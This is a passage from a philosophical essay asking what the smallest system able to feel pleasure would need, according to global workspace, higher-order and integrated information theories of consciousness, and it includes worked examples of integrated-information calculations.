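Following Birch, Albantakis describes a "cautious" reading of global workspace theory, which holds that global broadcasting is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults. She also notes that Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, who modelled a workspace in 1998, said explicitly that their simple model did not completely describe a conscious workspace.

On this reading, the mechanism is enough for consciousness only when the rest of the system is suitable. Tiny networks then aren't counterexamples to the theory, and the theory gives no support to the pleasure generator. Shevlin objects that the explanation would be incomplete even for people, because if a mechanism produces consciousness in a human brain but not in a simple robot, something else in the human brain must be contributing.

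This modest reply fits the evidence better than one might expect, because every experimental participant also has the rest of a working brain.

### How much intuitions count

Premise 3 rests almost entirely on intuition. An ecologist can compare a toy model of foxes and rabbits with counts of real animals, but, as Albantakis acknowledges, nobody can check in the same way whether a toy network is conscious. Doerig and colleagues think a theory should explain cases in which a stimulus is sometimes consciously perceived and sometimes not. *Response to commentaries on 'hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness'* (2021) reports broad agreement on this requirement, but no such cases exist for a network of two neurons.

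People learned to recognise consciousness in creatures with faces and bodies, so their confidence that two neurons feel nothing may be weak evidence. But giving up premise 3 doesn't show that tiny systems are conscious. Premise 1 still needs its own evidence, and the available evidence comes from whole human and animal brains. Dismissing intuitions about tiny networks is therefore not enough to justify building hedonium out of them.

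There is also evidence against recurrence theories that does not depend on intuitions about tiny systems. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) cites neurophysiological studies that found recurrent processing in the visual cortex for objects that were not consciously visible. If those studies are right, recurrence is not sufficient for consciousness even inside a working brain. A defender could answer that the recurrent circuit has its own experience, which the rest of the brain cannot report, but then no report could count against the theory.

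### Cheap pleasure and common experience

Suppose that recurrence is sufficient for consciousness after all. Suppose also that Barlassina and Hayward are right that a pleasant experience is the command "More of me!", and that a state gives this command simply by tending to prolong itself. Two neurons that excite each other would then be enough to produce pleasure. The ten billion neurons in the example of the line could form five billion such pairs.

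On the same assumptions, ordinary brains are already full of such generators, and so are computer chips that store information in latches. The title of the forum post *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, which cites the small network argument, states a more sweeping version of this conclusion. Much of the experience would presumably be unpleasant, since a circuit that damps its own activity would implement the command "Less of me!". Hedonium would take very little to make, but an engineer would have to know how much pleasure and pain some matter already contained before she could claim that converting it into hedonium was an improvement.

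An added condition would make experience rarer and increase the computation needed for hedonium. The leading candidates are concepts, general reasoning, agency and a point of view, which are close to the faculties that Bostrom's AI strips out to save computation. If any of them is necessary, hedonium would have to include it. Nobody has yet described any of these conditions precisely enough to say how many neurons it would take.

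## What global workspace theory requires

According to global workspace theory, consciousness depends on sharing a content among many parts of a mind. A pleasure generator has few parts, so whether it could be conscious on this theory depends on how many parts must receive the content and what they must do with it.

### From module to broadcast

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out the theory in 1988. *The conscious access hypothesis* (Baars, 2002) traces it to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on cognitive architectures, which are models of how the parts of a mind exchange information. In Baars's model, specialised systems called modules do most of the brain's work in parallel and largely on their own. One recognises faces, another parses sentences, and another keeps the body upright, all normally without awareness.

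Suppose a woman is eating a peach while reading a newspaper on a noisy street. Her taste, reading and hearing modules all produce signals that compete to enter the workspace. A signal gains strength when several modules support it or when she pays attention to it, and an urgent one can enter even if she is absorbed in the paper. The workspace holds very little at a time, so most signals don't get in. If the taste signal does, the workspace broadcasts it to other modules, its consumers. Memory can store it, planning can use it to decide whether to buy more peaches, and speech can report it.

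The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache turned global workspace theory into a hypothesis about neurons. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes neurons with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex, that amplify the winning signal and share it across the cortex. A stimulus that crosses a threshold enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden jump to widespread activity that sustains itself. A weaker stimulus causes only local activity that soon dies away. Dehaene and Naccache consider these details largely irrelevant to whether machines could be conscious, so a machine might not need such neurons.

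### Which features are essential

Theorists disagree about how much of this a system needs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare three published lists of requirements and test some of the items by imagining a conscious being without them. If a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, she would presumably be conscious of more, so a small store is not essential. If she acquired a module that could send information to the workspace but not receive any, she would not lose consciousness, so a content does not have to reach every module. They conclude that, if the theory is right, a system is conscious just in case it meets four conditions:

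1. It contains modules that work in parallel.
2. The modules' representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules' activity and the current state of the workspace influence which ones win.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, in part to make them more coherent with each other and over time.
4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to "sufficiently many" of the modules.

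They don't say how many modules are enough, but the artificial agent they design to meet the conditions gives a clue. It has one module for perception, one for beliefs, and one for desires and plans, and its workspace sends results back to only the last two.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider the functions of a workspace, which helps a mind pick out important information, settle on one interpretation, coordinate its modules and correct its mistakes. Looking at these functions is a sensible way to find out which features matter in an agent, but a pleasure generator doesn't need to do any of these things.

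### Stripping a workspace down

In a thought experiment, an engineer builds a pleasure generator to this specification, then removes every part that seems unnecessary. In the full version, modules for taste, hearing and warmth compete for a small workspace, which broadcasts the winning signal to systems for evaluation, memory, planning, report and action. The taste module produces the signal for a ripe peach, which the engineer makes strong enough to win every time.

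She first removes the rival contents. The taste must still cross the threshold for ignition, but it has no competitors, so the generator no longer selects anything. Shanahan (2005), in *Global Access, Embodiment, and the Conscious Subject*, argues that the idea of a winner makes sense only if there is a common standard of success, which in an animal comes from the shared task of keeping its body intact and well. The generator has no such task. Its limited capacity also has no effect, because even if the store has room for only one content, it never has to exclude another.

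The generator now fails Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's second condition, but it is hard to believe that this alone would end an experience. If every other signal in the woman's brain stopped for a second, the lack of competition would surely not make the taste of the peach disappear. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that her brain would still be capable of having signals compete, while the generator is not.

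The next thing to remove from the machine is long-term memory. Shanahan allows that people with severe amnesia from damage to the hippocampus can be conscious subjects, so this loss seems harmless as long as the workspace can hold the taste for a moment. If planning is removed too, the machine can no longer use the taste to decide what to do later, but the taste still reaches evaluation, report and action, and "global" still has a reasonable meaning.

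The theory covers animals that can't talk, so it doesn't require a speech system. But removing all report would also remove some of the self-monitoring that Dehaene and Naccache require of a conscious machine. The machine has to detect its errors, judge how likely it is to reach a goal, and report such things to itself even if it never says them aloud. A generator without goals could do very little of this. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't include self-monitoring in their conditions, so by their standard the loss of report only reduces the number of consumers.

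Once action is removed as well, only evaluation receives the taste, and "global" no longer means anything. One module is now connected directly to another, which is the kind of pairwise link the theory contrasts with a workspace. Stricter definitions require broadcast to every module, which oddly becomes easier to achieve as modules are removed. Taken literally, a workspace with no modules would meet that requirement. Requiring broadcast to "sufficiently many" modules avoids this problem but doesn't specify how many an engineer must build.

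### Used, available or only sent

Finally, the engineer removes evaluation but leaves the outgoing connections in place. The taste ignites the workspace and the signal travels down every line, but nothing receives it. Shanahan compares a workspace to a local radio station that broadcasts news its listeners have phoned in. In this case, the station is still broadcasting but has no listeners. Whether the taste is still conscious depends on whether the theory requires a content to be used, to be available for use, or only to be sent.

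Baars comes closest to requiring that other modules use the broadcast content. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, he held that a content can stay in the workspace only if the modules that receive it return positive feedback. He meant this to explain why people stop noticing familiar things, since a familiar signal gives the receiving modules no new information. A broadcast with no modules left to receive it would get no feedback, so it would fade. A constant pleasure might fade even with all its receiving modules in place, because it would eventually give them no new information.

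Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, also counts a broadcast as successful only if it affects the receivers. In his computer model, a broadcast succeeds when the activity in a receiving area comes to resemble that in the workspace. An area with no stored pattern close enough to the broadcast becomes inactive. By this measure, nothing has been broadcast if there are no receivers.

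Most statements of the theory require only that a content be available for further use. Requiring that every content actually be used would be too strict, since the woman can taste the peach without remembering it, mentioning it or doing anything about it. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness*, Dehaene and Naccache (2001) identify conscious experience with the "global availability of information through the workspace". Their 2026 commentary describes broadcasting a content "so that any processor can read it and act on it". A content can meet this standard even if nothing uses it, but the abandoned broadcast can't, because there is no processor to read the content.

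The bare generator meets the requirement only on the third reading, which is hard to defend. If nothing has to receive the signal, the length of the wires can't matter. The engineer could cut them right where they leave the workspace, and the signal would still count as sent. Being sent would then amount to being active in a store. Unconscious modules also hold active contents, so the theory would no longer distinguish conscious contents from unconscious ones.

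Block (2001), in *Paradox and cross purposes in recent work on consciousness*, distinguishes functionalists, who identify consciousness with the role of being globally accessible, from physicalists, who identify it with the biological state that fills this role. A physicalist could therefore say that the ignited state remains conscious after the systems that use it are gone, much as Lewis's madman is in pain although his pain has the wrong effects. On this view, the generator could still produce conscious experience, but the engineer would have to copy the right biology, and the workspace blueprint would not specify which biological features matter.

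If an experience depends on availability, disconnecting an idle consumer module could end it. The disposition reading of pleasure's role has the same awkward consequence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find it incredible that adding one more connection could extinguish consciousness, and it is nearly as hard to believe that removing one could. Yet when they imagine removing all the modules, they have no strong intuition that the remaining workspace is conscious.

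One solution is to say that consciousness comes in degrees. In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel contrasts Dehaene's view, on which a content either enters the workspace completely or stays out, with Daniel Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame. A content can be more or less famous in the brain, depending on how many processes it can influence. On Dennett's view, no single removal would be decisive. The taste might become less conscious with each consumer the engineer removed, and it would have no fame once none were left.

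### What would make the content pleasant

A workspace can broadcast the smell of sewage as well as the taste of a peach, so being in the workspace can't by itself make a content pleasant. The content might be pleasant because it carries a valence label, which marks how good it is, or because of how the systems that evaluate broadcast contents respond to it.

Shanahan's computer model works in the second way. Its nearly 40,000 artificial neurons control a simulated robot that stands among three coloured cylinders. In one run the robot sees the green cylinder and initially favours a right turn. Before moving, it rehearses the turn internally. An image of the red cylinder, which it would see next, enters the workspace and activates a small group of "punish" neurons, which make a right turn less likely. The robot then rehearses a left turn. An image of the blue cylinder activates "reward" neurons,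 and the robot turns left.

The image of the blue cylinder has value for the robot only because training connected it to the reward neurons, which lie outside the workspace. Without those neurons, the same image could still appear in the workspace, but it would have no value. If pleasure works like this, removing evaluation from the generator removes the pleasure, and it also ends the broadcast because evaluation was the last consumer.

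Global workspace theory treats activity outside the workspace as unconscious. Even if the robot were conscious of the blue cylinder, its reward neurons, which are outside the workspace, would add only an unfelt reaction, at best a kind of "liking". Shanahan puts words such as "emotion" in scare quotes when he applies them to the robot. A person who enjoys a peach is aware of both its taste and how good it tastes. For that to happen in a workspace, the result of the evaluation presumably has to enter it too, so the label is needed after all.

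A label alone can't make the experience positive either. Like the sign of a learning agent's reward, a marker attached to the taste could stand for "good" or "bad", and which one it stands for presumably depends on how other systems respond. They might prolong the state, seek more of it or produce a report that it is delicious. Shanahan's 2005 paper makes the more general point that broadcasting information is useful only if the receivers can interpret the code. So a workspace theorist probably needs both the label and the systems that respond to it. An evaluative system would respond to the taste and send its evaluation into the workspace, and other systems would respond to that evaluation as something good. This is a natural extension of the theory, since Dehaene and his colleagues included evaluative systems among the five main modules in their 1998 model.

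Someone who holds a phenomenal theory of pleasure can object that a state might feel good regardless of how other systems treat it. If so, an engineer might be able to use global workspace theory to make a label conscious, but she would need another source to learn which label feels good.

On the combined view, the smallest workspace that feels pleasure would have a source for the taste, a store that can ignite, an evaluative system that both reads from the store and writes to it, and at least one more consumer. It would probably also need a rival content, if competition is essential. This system has more parts than a bare pleasure generator, but it could still be small enough for the small model objection to apply.

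### Beyond the human brain

All of this assumes that the theory is true of things very unlike people, and Schwitzgebel argues that nobody is in a position to know that. The theory would hold everywhere if it followed from the concept of consciousness, but he doubts that it does, because consciousness outside a workspace is at least conceivable. Otherwise the theory has to rest on evidence, which comes from people and perhaps other vertebrates. Even if consciousness and the workspace always went together in them, they might not in an octopus, whose nervous system is spread through its body and often works in fairly independent parts.

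Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar worry, which they call the within/between objection. Researchers have mainly used the theory to distinguish conscious from unconscious information within one person, and it may not distinguish conscious beings from unconscious ones. As with the small model objection, they respond by asking critics to name the missing condition. That is a fair demand of someone who denies that a workspace is enough for consciousness, but Schwitzgebel doesn't need to deny that, because he claims only that the evidence can't establish a universal theory.

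Dehaene and Naccache say that the entry of information into the workspace is what we call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". Replying to an earlier paper by Dehaene, Schwitzgebel says that if this is a definition, a conscious machine is easy to build, but the definition leaves open whether the machine has any experience.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a language model has a small set of internal representations that it can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, much like the contents of a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache welcome the result but point out that the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. The result also doesn't establish that the model feels anything.

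Schwitzgebel also questions whether consciousness and the workspace coincide in people. If you were feeling your shoes a minute ago without attending to them, you probably had an experience outside the workspace, since unattended sensations have little influence on anything else. But people who believe they feel their shoes all day may be mistaken, because checking for the feeling draws attention to it, just as opening a refrigerator to check the light turns it on.

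A 1960 experiment by George Sperling raises a similar problem. He briefly showed people three rows of four numbers. When he asked for one row, they recalled about 3.3 of its 4 numbers, although they hadn't known which row he would choose. When he asked for the whole grid, they recalled only about 4.5 of the 12. Tim Bayne and David Chalmers take this to show that people experience the whole grid but have access to only part of it. Shanahan replies that the workspace may broadcast the layout and some of the details, while the rest is held in an unconscious visual buffer that fades before people can finish answering.

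The same dispute arises for pleasure. Someone reading in a warm armchair may seem to enjoy the warmth while her attention is on the book. If she feels this pleasure the whole time, some pleasures need little or no broadcast, and a generator that fails every condition of the theory might still feel one. If she feels it only when she stops to check, her case is not evidence that the generator could feel pleasure.

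The workspace may also contain unconscious contents. A speaker's wish to impress her colleagues can shape her words and manner throughout a talk even when she isn't thinking about it. A workspace theorist could answer that consciousness requires availability to introspection, which the wish lacks. But Schwitzgebel points out that defining the workspace by introspection would turn the theory into a higher-order one.

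## What higher-order theories require

According to higher-order theories, a pleasant state is felt when its subject is aware of being in that state, so a system that feels pleasure needs some way to represent its own state.

### Awareness of one's own states

Few people would call a pain conscious if the person in pain were wholly unaware of it. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) build on this thought in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, starting from the transitivity principle that a state is conscious only if one is "appropriately aware of oneself" as having it.

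The word "appropriately" excludes awareness that seems indirect. If a trusted friend tells a man he is jealous and he believes it, his jealousy may still not be conscious. The awareness has to seem to arise without inference or observation. A generator could meet this condition easily, since a machine that makes no inferences has none to notice. The word "oneself" is harder to satisfy, because something in the generator has to represent the generator itself.

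Higher-order theorists explain awareness of a mental state by a second mental state that represents the first. The second state is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious too, it would need a third state to represent it, and so on without end. On this account, an engineer building a conscious system would not have to find any component that is conscious by itself.

But representing a thing doesn't normally make it conscious. A rock doesn't become conscious when someone looks at it, and neither does a doctor's liver when she thinks "I am metabolising bilirubin". Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that nobody can represent herself as being in a rock's state, and that human beings are not built so that liver states trigger spontaneous awareness. The second reply is weak for artificial systems, because an engineer could build the missing connection. Laptops already monitor their own temperature,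 so to exclude them the theory has to require that the represented state be mental. The generator would then need a state that already counts as an unconscious pleasure, or at least a way of representing itself as having one. Weisberg and Rosenthal explain sensations by their role in distinguishing perceptible properties, such as red and green, but pleasantness is not obviously a property of that sort, so a separate theory of pleasure is needed.

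Some higher-order theories set no requirements for generating positively valenced experience. *Phenomenally HOT*, a blog post about a seminar that the philosopher Ned Block co-taught, reports his distinction between modest and ambitious versions. A modest theory explains only what it is to be aware of a state, and allows that a sensation might feel like something without such awareness. Only ambitious theories, which try to explain feeling itself, imply requirements for building a system that has such experience.

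### Three designs

David Rosenthal holds that the higher-order state is a thought. Other theorists have compared it to perception, but no sense organ detects mental states, and a perception would not represent the detected state as one's own. On Rosenthal's theory, a system with positively valenced experience would need an unconscious hedonic state, concepts of itself and of being pleased, and a mechanism by which the hedonic state causes the thought "I am pleased".

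The higher-order thought must actually occur, and a disposition to have it isn't enough. In 2000, Carruthers defended a dispositional version, on which a first-order state is conscious if a system for reading minds, including one's own, can access it. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that people are always disposed to notice the feeling in their left foot, though it isn't always conscious, and that being disposed to see something is different from seeing it. The dispositional version would also mean, once again, that disconnecting a system while it was idle, here the mind-reading system, could end the generator's pleasure.

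In *The HOROR Theory of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Richard Brown locates the feeling in the second, higher-order state. On his account, a person consciously sees red when she has a representation with roughly the content "I, myself, am having this visual representation of red". The "I, myself" explains why the experience is hers, and the rest explains why it is an experience of red. There is nothing it is like to be in the first-order state, which mostly accounts for behaviour such as picking out the red apple. A pleasure generator doesn't behave, so it doesn't need a first-order state for that purpose. On Brown's theory, it could consist of one higher-order representation and whatever is necessary to give that representation its content.

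The third design comes from Hakwan Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring. Lau thinks the brain has to distinguish real perceptions from noise in its own circuits, and that a monitoring system marks a first-order state as real so that later systems can rely on it. His model is a pair of artificial networks, one that produces imitations and one that learns to detect them. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that such a mark makes anyone aware of being in a state, since it doesn't fully represent the state. Lau himself doesn't endorse the transitivity principle.

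His generator would need a hedonic signal, a monitor and some system to use the monitor's result, but perhaps no concepts of self or pleasure. What the monitor would check is less clear. Jean-Dominique Bauby really enjoyed meals he only imagined, so the monitor can't be checking whether there is any food. It might check whether the hedonic signal is more than random firing. In a generator with a steady, noiseless signal, the result would always be "yes", and an engineer might replace the monitor with a wire fixed at "yes". Whether the wire would be enough again depends on whether the theory requires a component that could have given a different result.

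### A pointer or a description

A monitor might produce only a confidence signal, a number indicating how reliable the first-order state is. A pointer would do slightly more by picking out the state, as in "I am in *that* state". Neither describes the state as pleasant, and both require much less computation than a thought that uses the concept of pleasure.

Brown describes a view, developed with Lau, on which the higher-order state ensures that there is some experience and the first-order state determines what the experience is like. If the higher-order state pointed to no first-order state, a person might have the impression of seeing something, without any particular colour. The hedonic counterpart would presumably be an experience of being in some state, with no pleasantness. A generator built on this plan would need the first-order pleasure.

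Brown prefers descriptions because he doesn't see how a pointer could carry the feel up from a first-order state. If two generators had identical pointers, one aimed at a pleasant state and the other at an unpleasant one, the whole difference between pleasant and unpleasant experience would lie in two states that, according to the theory, feel like nothing on their own. The theory would then have to explain why the goodness, if it comes from the first-order state, is absent until something points there. Brown allows that the pointer view might work if redness, or in this case pleasantness, were a basic property that no physical account could explain. An engineer would then have to find the state with that property without help from higher-order theory.

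Sam Coleman has proposed a view between the two. Rosenthal (2018), in *Misrepresentation and mental appearance*, reports that Coleman includes "mental quotation" in the content of the higher-order state. A quoted word is physically present in the sentence that mentions it, so on the natural reading a quoted pleasure would be present in the thought about it. If the proposal worked, the first-order pleasure would again be necessary, but Rosenthal rejects it.

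There is some evidence that concepts affect experience. People who learn the vocabulary of wine seem to taste distinctions they missed before, and Rosenthal takes this to show that new concepts let them represent their own sensations in finer detail. Brown is more cautious, since the new concepts might change the first-order taste instead. If descriptions do determine the feel, a generator whose only hedonic concept was "pleased" could not feel bliss as opposed to mild contentment. It would need a concept of degree. Weisberg and Rosenthal suggest that people manage with comparative concepts such as "lighter than", but a generator with a single state has nothing to compare that state with.

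Weisberg and Rosenthal say it is unclear what could decide whether a given neural signal is a bare pointer or has the content of a thought. An engineer who copied a brain might therefore be unable to tell which of these two designs they had built.

### LeDoux and Brown on emotion

LeDoux and Brown (2017) apply the approach to feelings in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, using fear as their example. When a woman sees a snake at her feet, circuits centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, make her freeze and speed up her heart. Meanwhile, her cortex combines the sight of the snake with what she knows about snakes, fear and herself. This combined representation is still unconscious. She feels fear when a network that includes prefrontal and parietal cortex forms a further representation of the combined one. The amygdala and the racing heart influence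 the fear by changing what the network receives, but they do not constitute it.

They give four reasons for separating the amygdala's work from the feeling:

- Reports of fear match bodily reactions poorly.
- Pictures of threats that people deny seeing still activate the amygdala and provoke bodily reactions, and people report no fear.
- The same happens in patients with blindsight, who respond to things in a part of the visual field where damage to the visual cortex has left them unable to see consciously.
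- People with damage to the amygdala can still feel afraid.

If pleasure works in the same way, subcortical reward tissue kept alive in a dish would feel nothing, however strongly it fired. According to the survey *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness*, cognitive theories of emotion in general hold that humans share reward-seeking circuits with other animals, but that activity in those circuits is not enough for a felt emotion.

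The first three reasons rely on reports. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that subcortical circuits produce raw feelings without reflective awareness, which a person might well fail to report. LeDoux and Brown answer that the evidence for such feelings is unconvincing and that a feeling its owner cannot detect is hard to test for. The difficulty of testing is a fair objection to the method, but such a feeling could still exist. The fourth reason relies on patients who do report fear, which shows that fear doesn't need the amygdala. This doesn't rule out that some subcortical circuit could produce a feeling alone, and LeDoux and Brown themselves point out that fear can accompany activity in other survival circuits, such as those for temperature and thirst. Unfelt "liking" would fit their two-level picture, though they don't use it in their argument.

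Their requirements for an emotion are demanding. "Without the self there is no fear or love or joy", they write, and by the self they mean autobiographical memories about who one is and how one tends to act and feel. The woman also draws on an emotion schema, which is knowledge about fear that she began to acquire in childhood. A joyful generator would thus need autobiographical memories and a schema for joy, so much of the memory that Bostrom's AI deletes would have to be restored. An engineer might install invented memories, since the account does not seem to require them to be true.

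Sensory pleasure may require less, since a peach can taste good without the eater thinking about what it means for her life. LeDoux and Brown recognise a simpler kind of consciousness, called noetic, in which a creature is aware of facts but not of itself. They allow that an animal could in principle be noetically aware of danger, though they would not call this fear. By analogy, a generator might be noetically aware that something tastes good. LeDoux and Brown don't discuss whether such a state would be pleasant.

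### "I am pleased" with nothing beneath it

Representations can be wrong. Suppose a woman spontaneously thinks "I am pleased" when she is in no pleasant state, not even an unconscious one, and the thought is exactly like the one she has when she is pleased. What does she feel?

Rosenthal, Weisberg and Brown agree that she feels just what she would feel if the thought were true. Block thinks the case shows that the higher-order approach is incoherent. His objection runs roughly as follows:

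1. A state is conscious if and only if its subject is suitably aware of being in it.
2. The woman's experience is indistinguishable from conscious pleasure, so she is in some conscious state.
3. The only state she is aware of being in is a pleasure that doesn't exist.
4. A state that doesn't exist can't be conscious, so she is in no conscious state.

One response is that a higher-order thought about a pleasure could never occur without the pleasure itself. The philosopher Rocco Gennaro suggests that the higher-order state would not form without feedback from a first-order state. Uriah Kriegel gets a similar result by treating the two as parts of a single state, which isn't conscious if either part is missing. Weisberg and Rosenthal find these answers incomplete because they don't explain what accounts for the feeling when the pleasure does exist. If the higher-order thought accounts for it,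 the first-order pleasure contributes nothing to the feeling.

Weisberg and Rosenthal reject the fourth step. They think the woman is in some sense aware of a pleasure, just as Macbeth is aware of a dagger that isn't there, and they accept that a person can be in a conscious state that does not exist. Block had accused Weisberg of abusing the notion of what an experience is like. Weisberg (2011) accepts the charge but argues that Block's notion is not the one that matters for a theory of consciousness. For him and Rosenthal, consciousness is how a person's mental life appears to her, so there can't be a further question about whether the appearance is felt.

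Brown instead gives up the first step as an account of feeling. On his view, the woman's conscious state is the higher-order representation, and she needn't be aware of being in it. This is tidier, since the conscious state at least exists. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that there would then never be anything it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. Farrell's *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* examines the dispute and concludes that ambitious higher-order theories fail.

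I think Brown's reply is the better of the two, because it answers Block without claiming that a nonexistent state is conscious. But it only makes the theory consistent. Evidence that the higher-order state determines how an experience feels has to come from cases where the two levels differ. Weisberg and Rosenthal cite change blindness, in which a person seems to see an object as it was before a change while her visual system is already registering the new version. LeDoux and Brown cite a rare form of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with severe damage to the visual cortex have vivid visual hallucinations. Each case has another possible explanation. The visual system may keep the old representation alongside the new one, and LeDoux and Brown admit that the patients may retain sparse first-order representations. Both cases also concern vision, and neither involves someone representing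 a pleasure they did not have.

If Rosenthal, Weisberg or Brown is right, the simplest system that can have a pleasant experience needs no first-order pleasure. An engineer could leave out the reward circuitry, which is the one thing Bostrom's AI might keep, and build only the higher-order thought "I am pleased." A machine with that thought would feel pleased even if it also had an unconscious state of displeasure. Lau and Brown observe in *The Empirical Case for Conscious Experiences without First-Order Representations* that claiming experience follows the first-order content when the two conflict would, in a sense, mean rejecting the higher-order approach.

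The problem with this design is explaining how the thought gets its meaning. A card with "I am pleased" printed on it isn't thinking anything. Brown requires the representation to have assertoric force, meaning that it presents its content as true, and Weisberg and Rosenthal explain representation by functional role. In a person, pleasure usually causes the thought "I am pleased", and the thought affects what she says and does next. An occasional false instance of the thought keeps its meaning because most instances have these connections. In a machine that has never contained a pleasure and has no other systems, nothing makes the internal signal mean "I am pleased" rather than "I am cold". The engineer could build a full hedonic system, run it until the thought had acquired its role, and then remove everything else. But whether the machine felt anything would then depend on its history,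 a drawback shared by biological-function accounts of pleasure.

### Infants and animals

A newborn who licks its lips at sugar water probably has no concept of pleasure, or of itself as something that has mental states. If felt pleasure requires the thought "I am pleased", the newborn doesn't feel any. This objection is serious because most people are far surer that babies can feel pleasure than they are of any theory of consciousness. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that critics have often raised the same objection about animals, and that some higher-order theorists share Descartes's scepticism about animal consciousness. A higher-order theorist who wants to include babies has to weaken the requirement for concepts.

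Weisberg and Rosenthal point out that higher-order thoughts are rarely conscious, which makes the theory seem less intellectual, since the baby doesn't have to reflect on anything. But unconscious thoughts are also made of concepts, so the baby still needs those concepts and the generator still needs the same parts. Carruthers's dispositional version requires the capacity to form the thought but not the thought itself, so the generator would use less energy but need the same hardware.

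A thinner notion of self would require less of the generator. LeDoux and Brown say that the "I" in a traditional higher-order thought represents a state as one's own only in an extremely thin sense, without self-awareness. A distinction between self and other that covers bodily sensations might be enough, and a baby could plausibly draw one. The generator could then do without the life story and might need only a marker that separates its own states from everything else. But if it represents only its own states, the marker has nothing to separate them from, and it is hard to say whether the machine has a minimal self or none.

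The requirement for a concept of pleasure is the hardest to relax. William Lycan compares higher-order awareness to perception and thinks that it uses representations without concepts, much as people see more shades of color than they can name. A baby could have such an inner monitor. In a generator, the monitor might be one unit whose activity rises and falls with that of a hedonic unit. This unit would do little more than track the other, and Herzog and colleagues expected their small network argument to apply to metarepresentation too. Lau's reality monitor also does without the concept, but he and Michel rule out tiny networks by requiring it to send its output to a general reasoning system. It is uncertain how much reasoning a newborn can do, and a generator would have to include that system too.

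## What integrated information theory requires

According to integrated information theory, a conscious system needs parts that affect one another in the right pattern. It doesn't need to broadcast anything, represent itself or reason. A pleasure generator could meet this requirement more easily than those of workspace or higher-order theories, but its experience might not be pleasant.

### From experience to a measure

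Giulio Tononi introduced the theory in 2004. He starts from experience itself and works out what a physical system would need in order to have one. The current version is the fourth, which Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) set out in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*. Besides the fact that experience exists, they list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They turn each property into a requirement on the substrate:

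| Every experience | So its substrate must |
|---|---|
| exists for the one who has it | have causes and effects within itself |
| is specific | pick out one particular cause and one particular effect |
| is a single whole | lose some of this causal power however it is divided |
| has definite borders | be one definite set of units |
| has a structure | contain groups of units with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

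For example, a woman who wakes up in a bedroom sees the wall in front of her, the bed and her own body in one experience. That experience doesn't stop halfway across the wall, and it doesn't include the wall behind her head.

Albantakis and colleagues hold that these requirements are jointly sufficient for consciousness, because any other property could be absent from some experience. This step is weak because matter might also have to meet a condition that doesn't show up as a feature of every experience. Similarly, a list of how all fires look and feel would leave out oxygen, but it wouldn't follow that fires can burn without it.

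### A loop of two gates

One of the published examples is a ring in which each unit copies the unit before it. The smallest ring has two units, A and B, which copy each other. It is an idealised version of the latch in a computer chip, and its transition table has four rows:

| A and B now | A and B one step later |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the ring is in the state 1, 1. It will certainly be in that state at the next step. If someone had set the ring to one of its four states at random, the probability would have been only 1/4. The theory measures the difference that the current state makes as

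p × log₂(p / q) = 1 × log₂(1 / 0.25) = 2,

where p is the probability of the effect given the current state and q is its probability by chance. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit an "ibit". The p in front lowers the value when the effect is uncertain.

The next step is to divide the ring and see how much of this power is lost. The probability of 1, 1 falls to 1/2 if random noise replaces the signal from B to A, and to 1/4 if noise replaces both signals. Substituting these probabilities for q gives losses of 1 and 2 ibits.

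The theory uses the division that makes the least difference, called the minimum partition. To compare divisions fairly, it first divides each loss by the number of connections the cut could affect. Here that gives 1/1 and 2/2, and the theory breaks the tie by choosing the division with the larger original loss. The ring therefore has 2 ibits of integrated information, or small phi (φ). The same calculation for the ring's past also gives 2. If the two results differed, the theory would take the smaller.

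Each of the six units in the published ring copies correctly with a probability of about 0.982, so all six are correct with a probability of 0.982⁶, or about 0.90. The minimum partition again replaces two signals with noise. The ring's φ is therefore about 0.90 × 2 × log₂(0.982/0.5), or 1.75, close to the 1.74 that Albantakis and colleagues report.

Now suppose the engineer removes the connection from B to A, so that A takes its state from outside and B copies A. Replacing B's influence on A with noise changes nothing, because B no longer influences A. The probabilities before and after the cut are equal, so the logarithm of their ratio is 0, and φ is 0. A longer chain also has a φ of 0 if signals travel only forwards, because it can always be cut somewhere without changing the probabilities.

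Small phi determines whether a system qualifies as conscious, and big phi (Φ) measures how much consciousness it has. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in all the causes and effects that groups of units have within the system, and in the overlaps between those causes and effects. In the ring of two, each unit has both its cause and its effect in the other unit, which contributes 1 ibit per unit. The overlap between the cause and effect adds another 1 ibit per unit, so Φ is 4. Φ is 7.65 for the published ring of six and 6,747 for a lattice of six units with many cross-connections.

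### Which units belong to the subject

Overlapping sets of units can all have some integrated information (φ). In a published network of three units, φ is 0.17 for A and B together, 0.13 for all three, and 0.06 for A alone. The exclusion rule selects the set with the highest value, so A and B form the conscious system, and neither the larger set nor A alone has an experience of its own.

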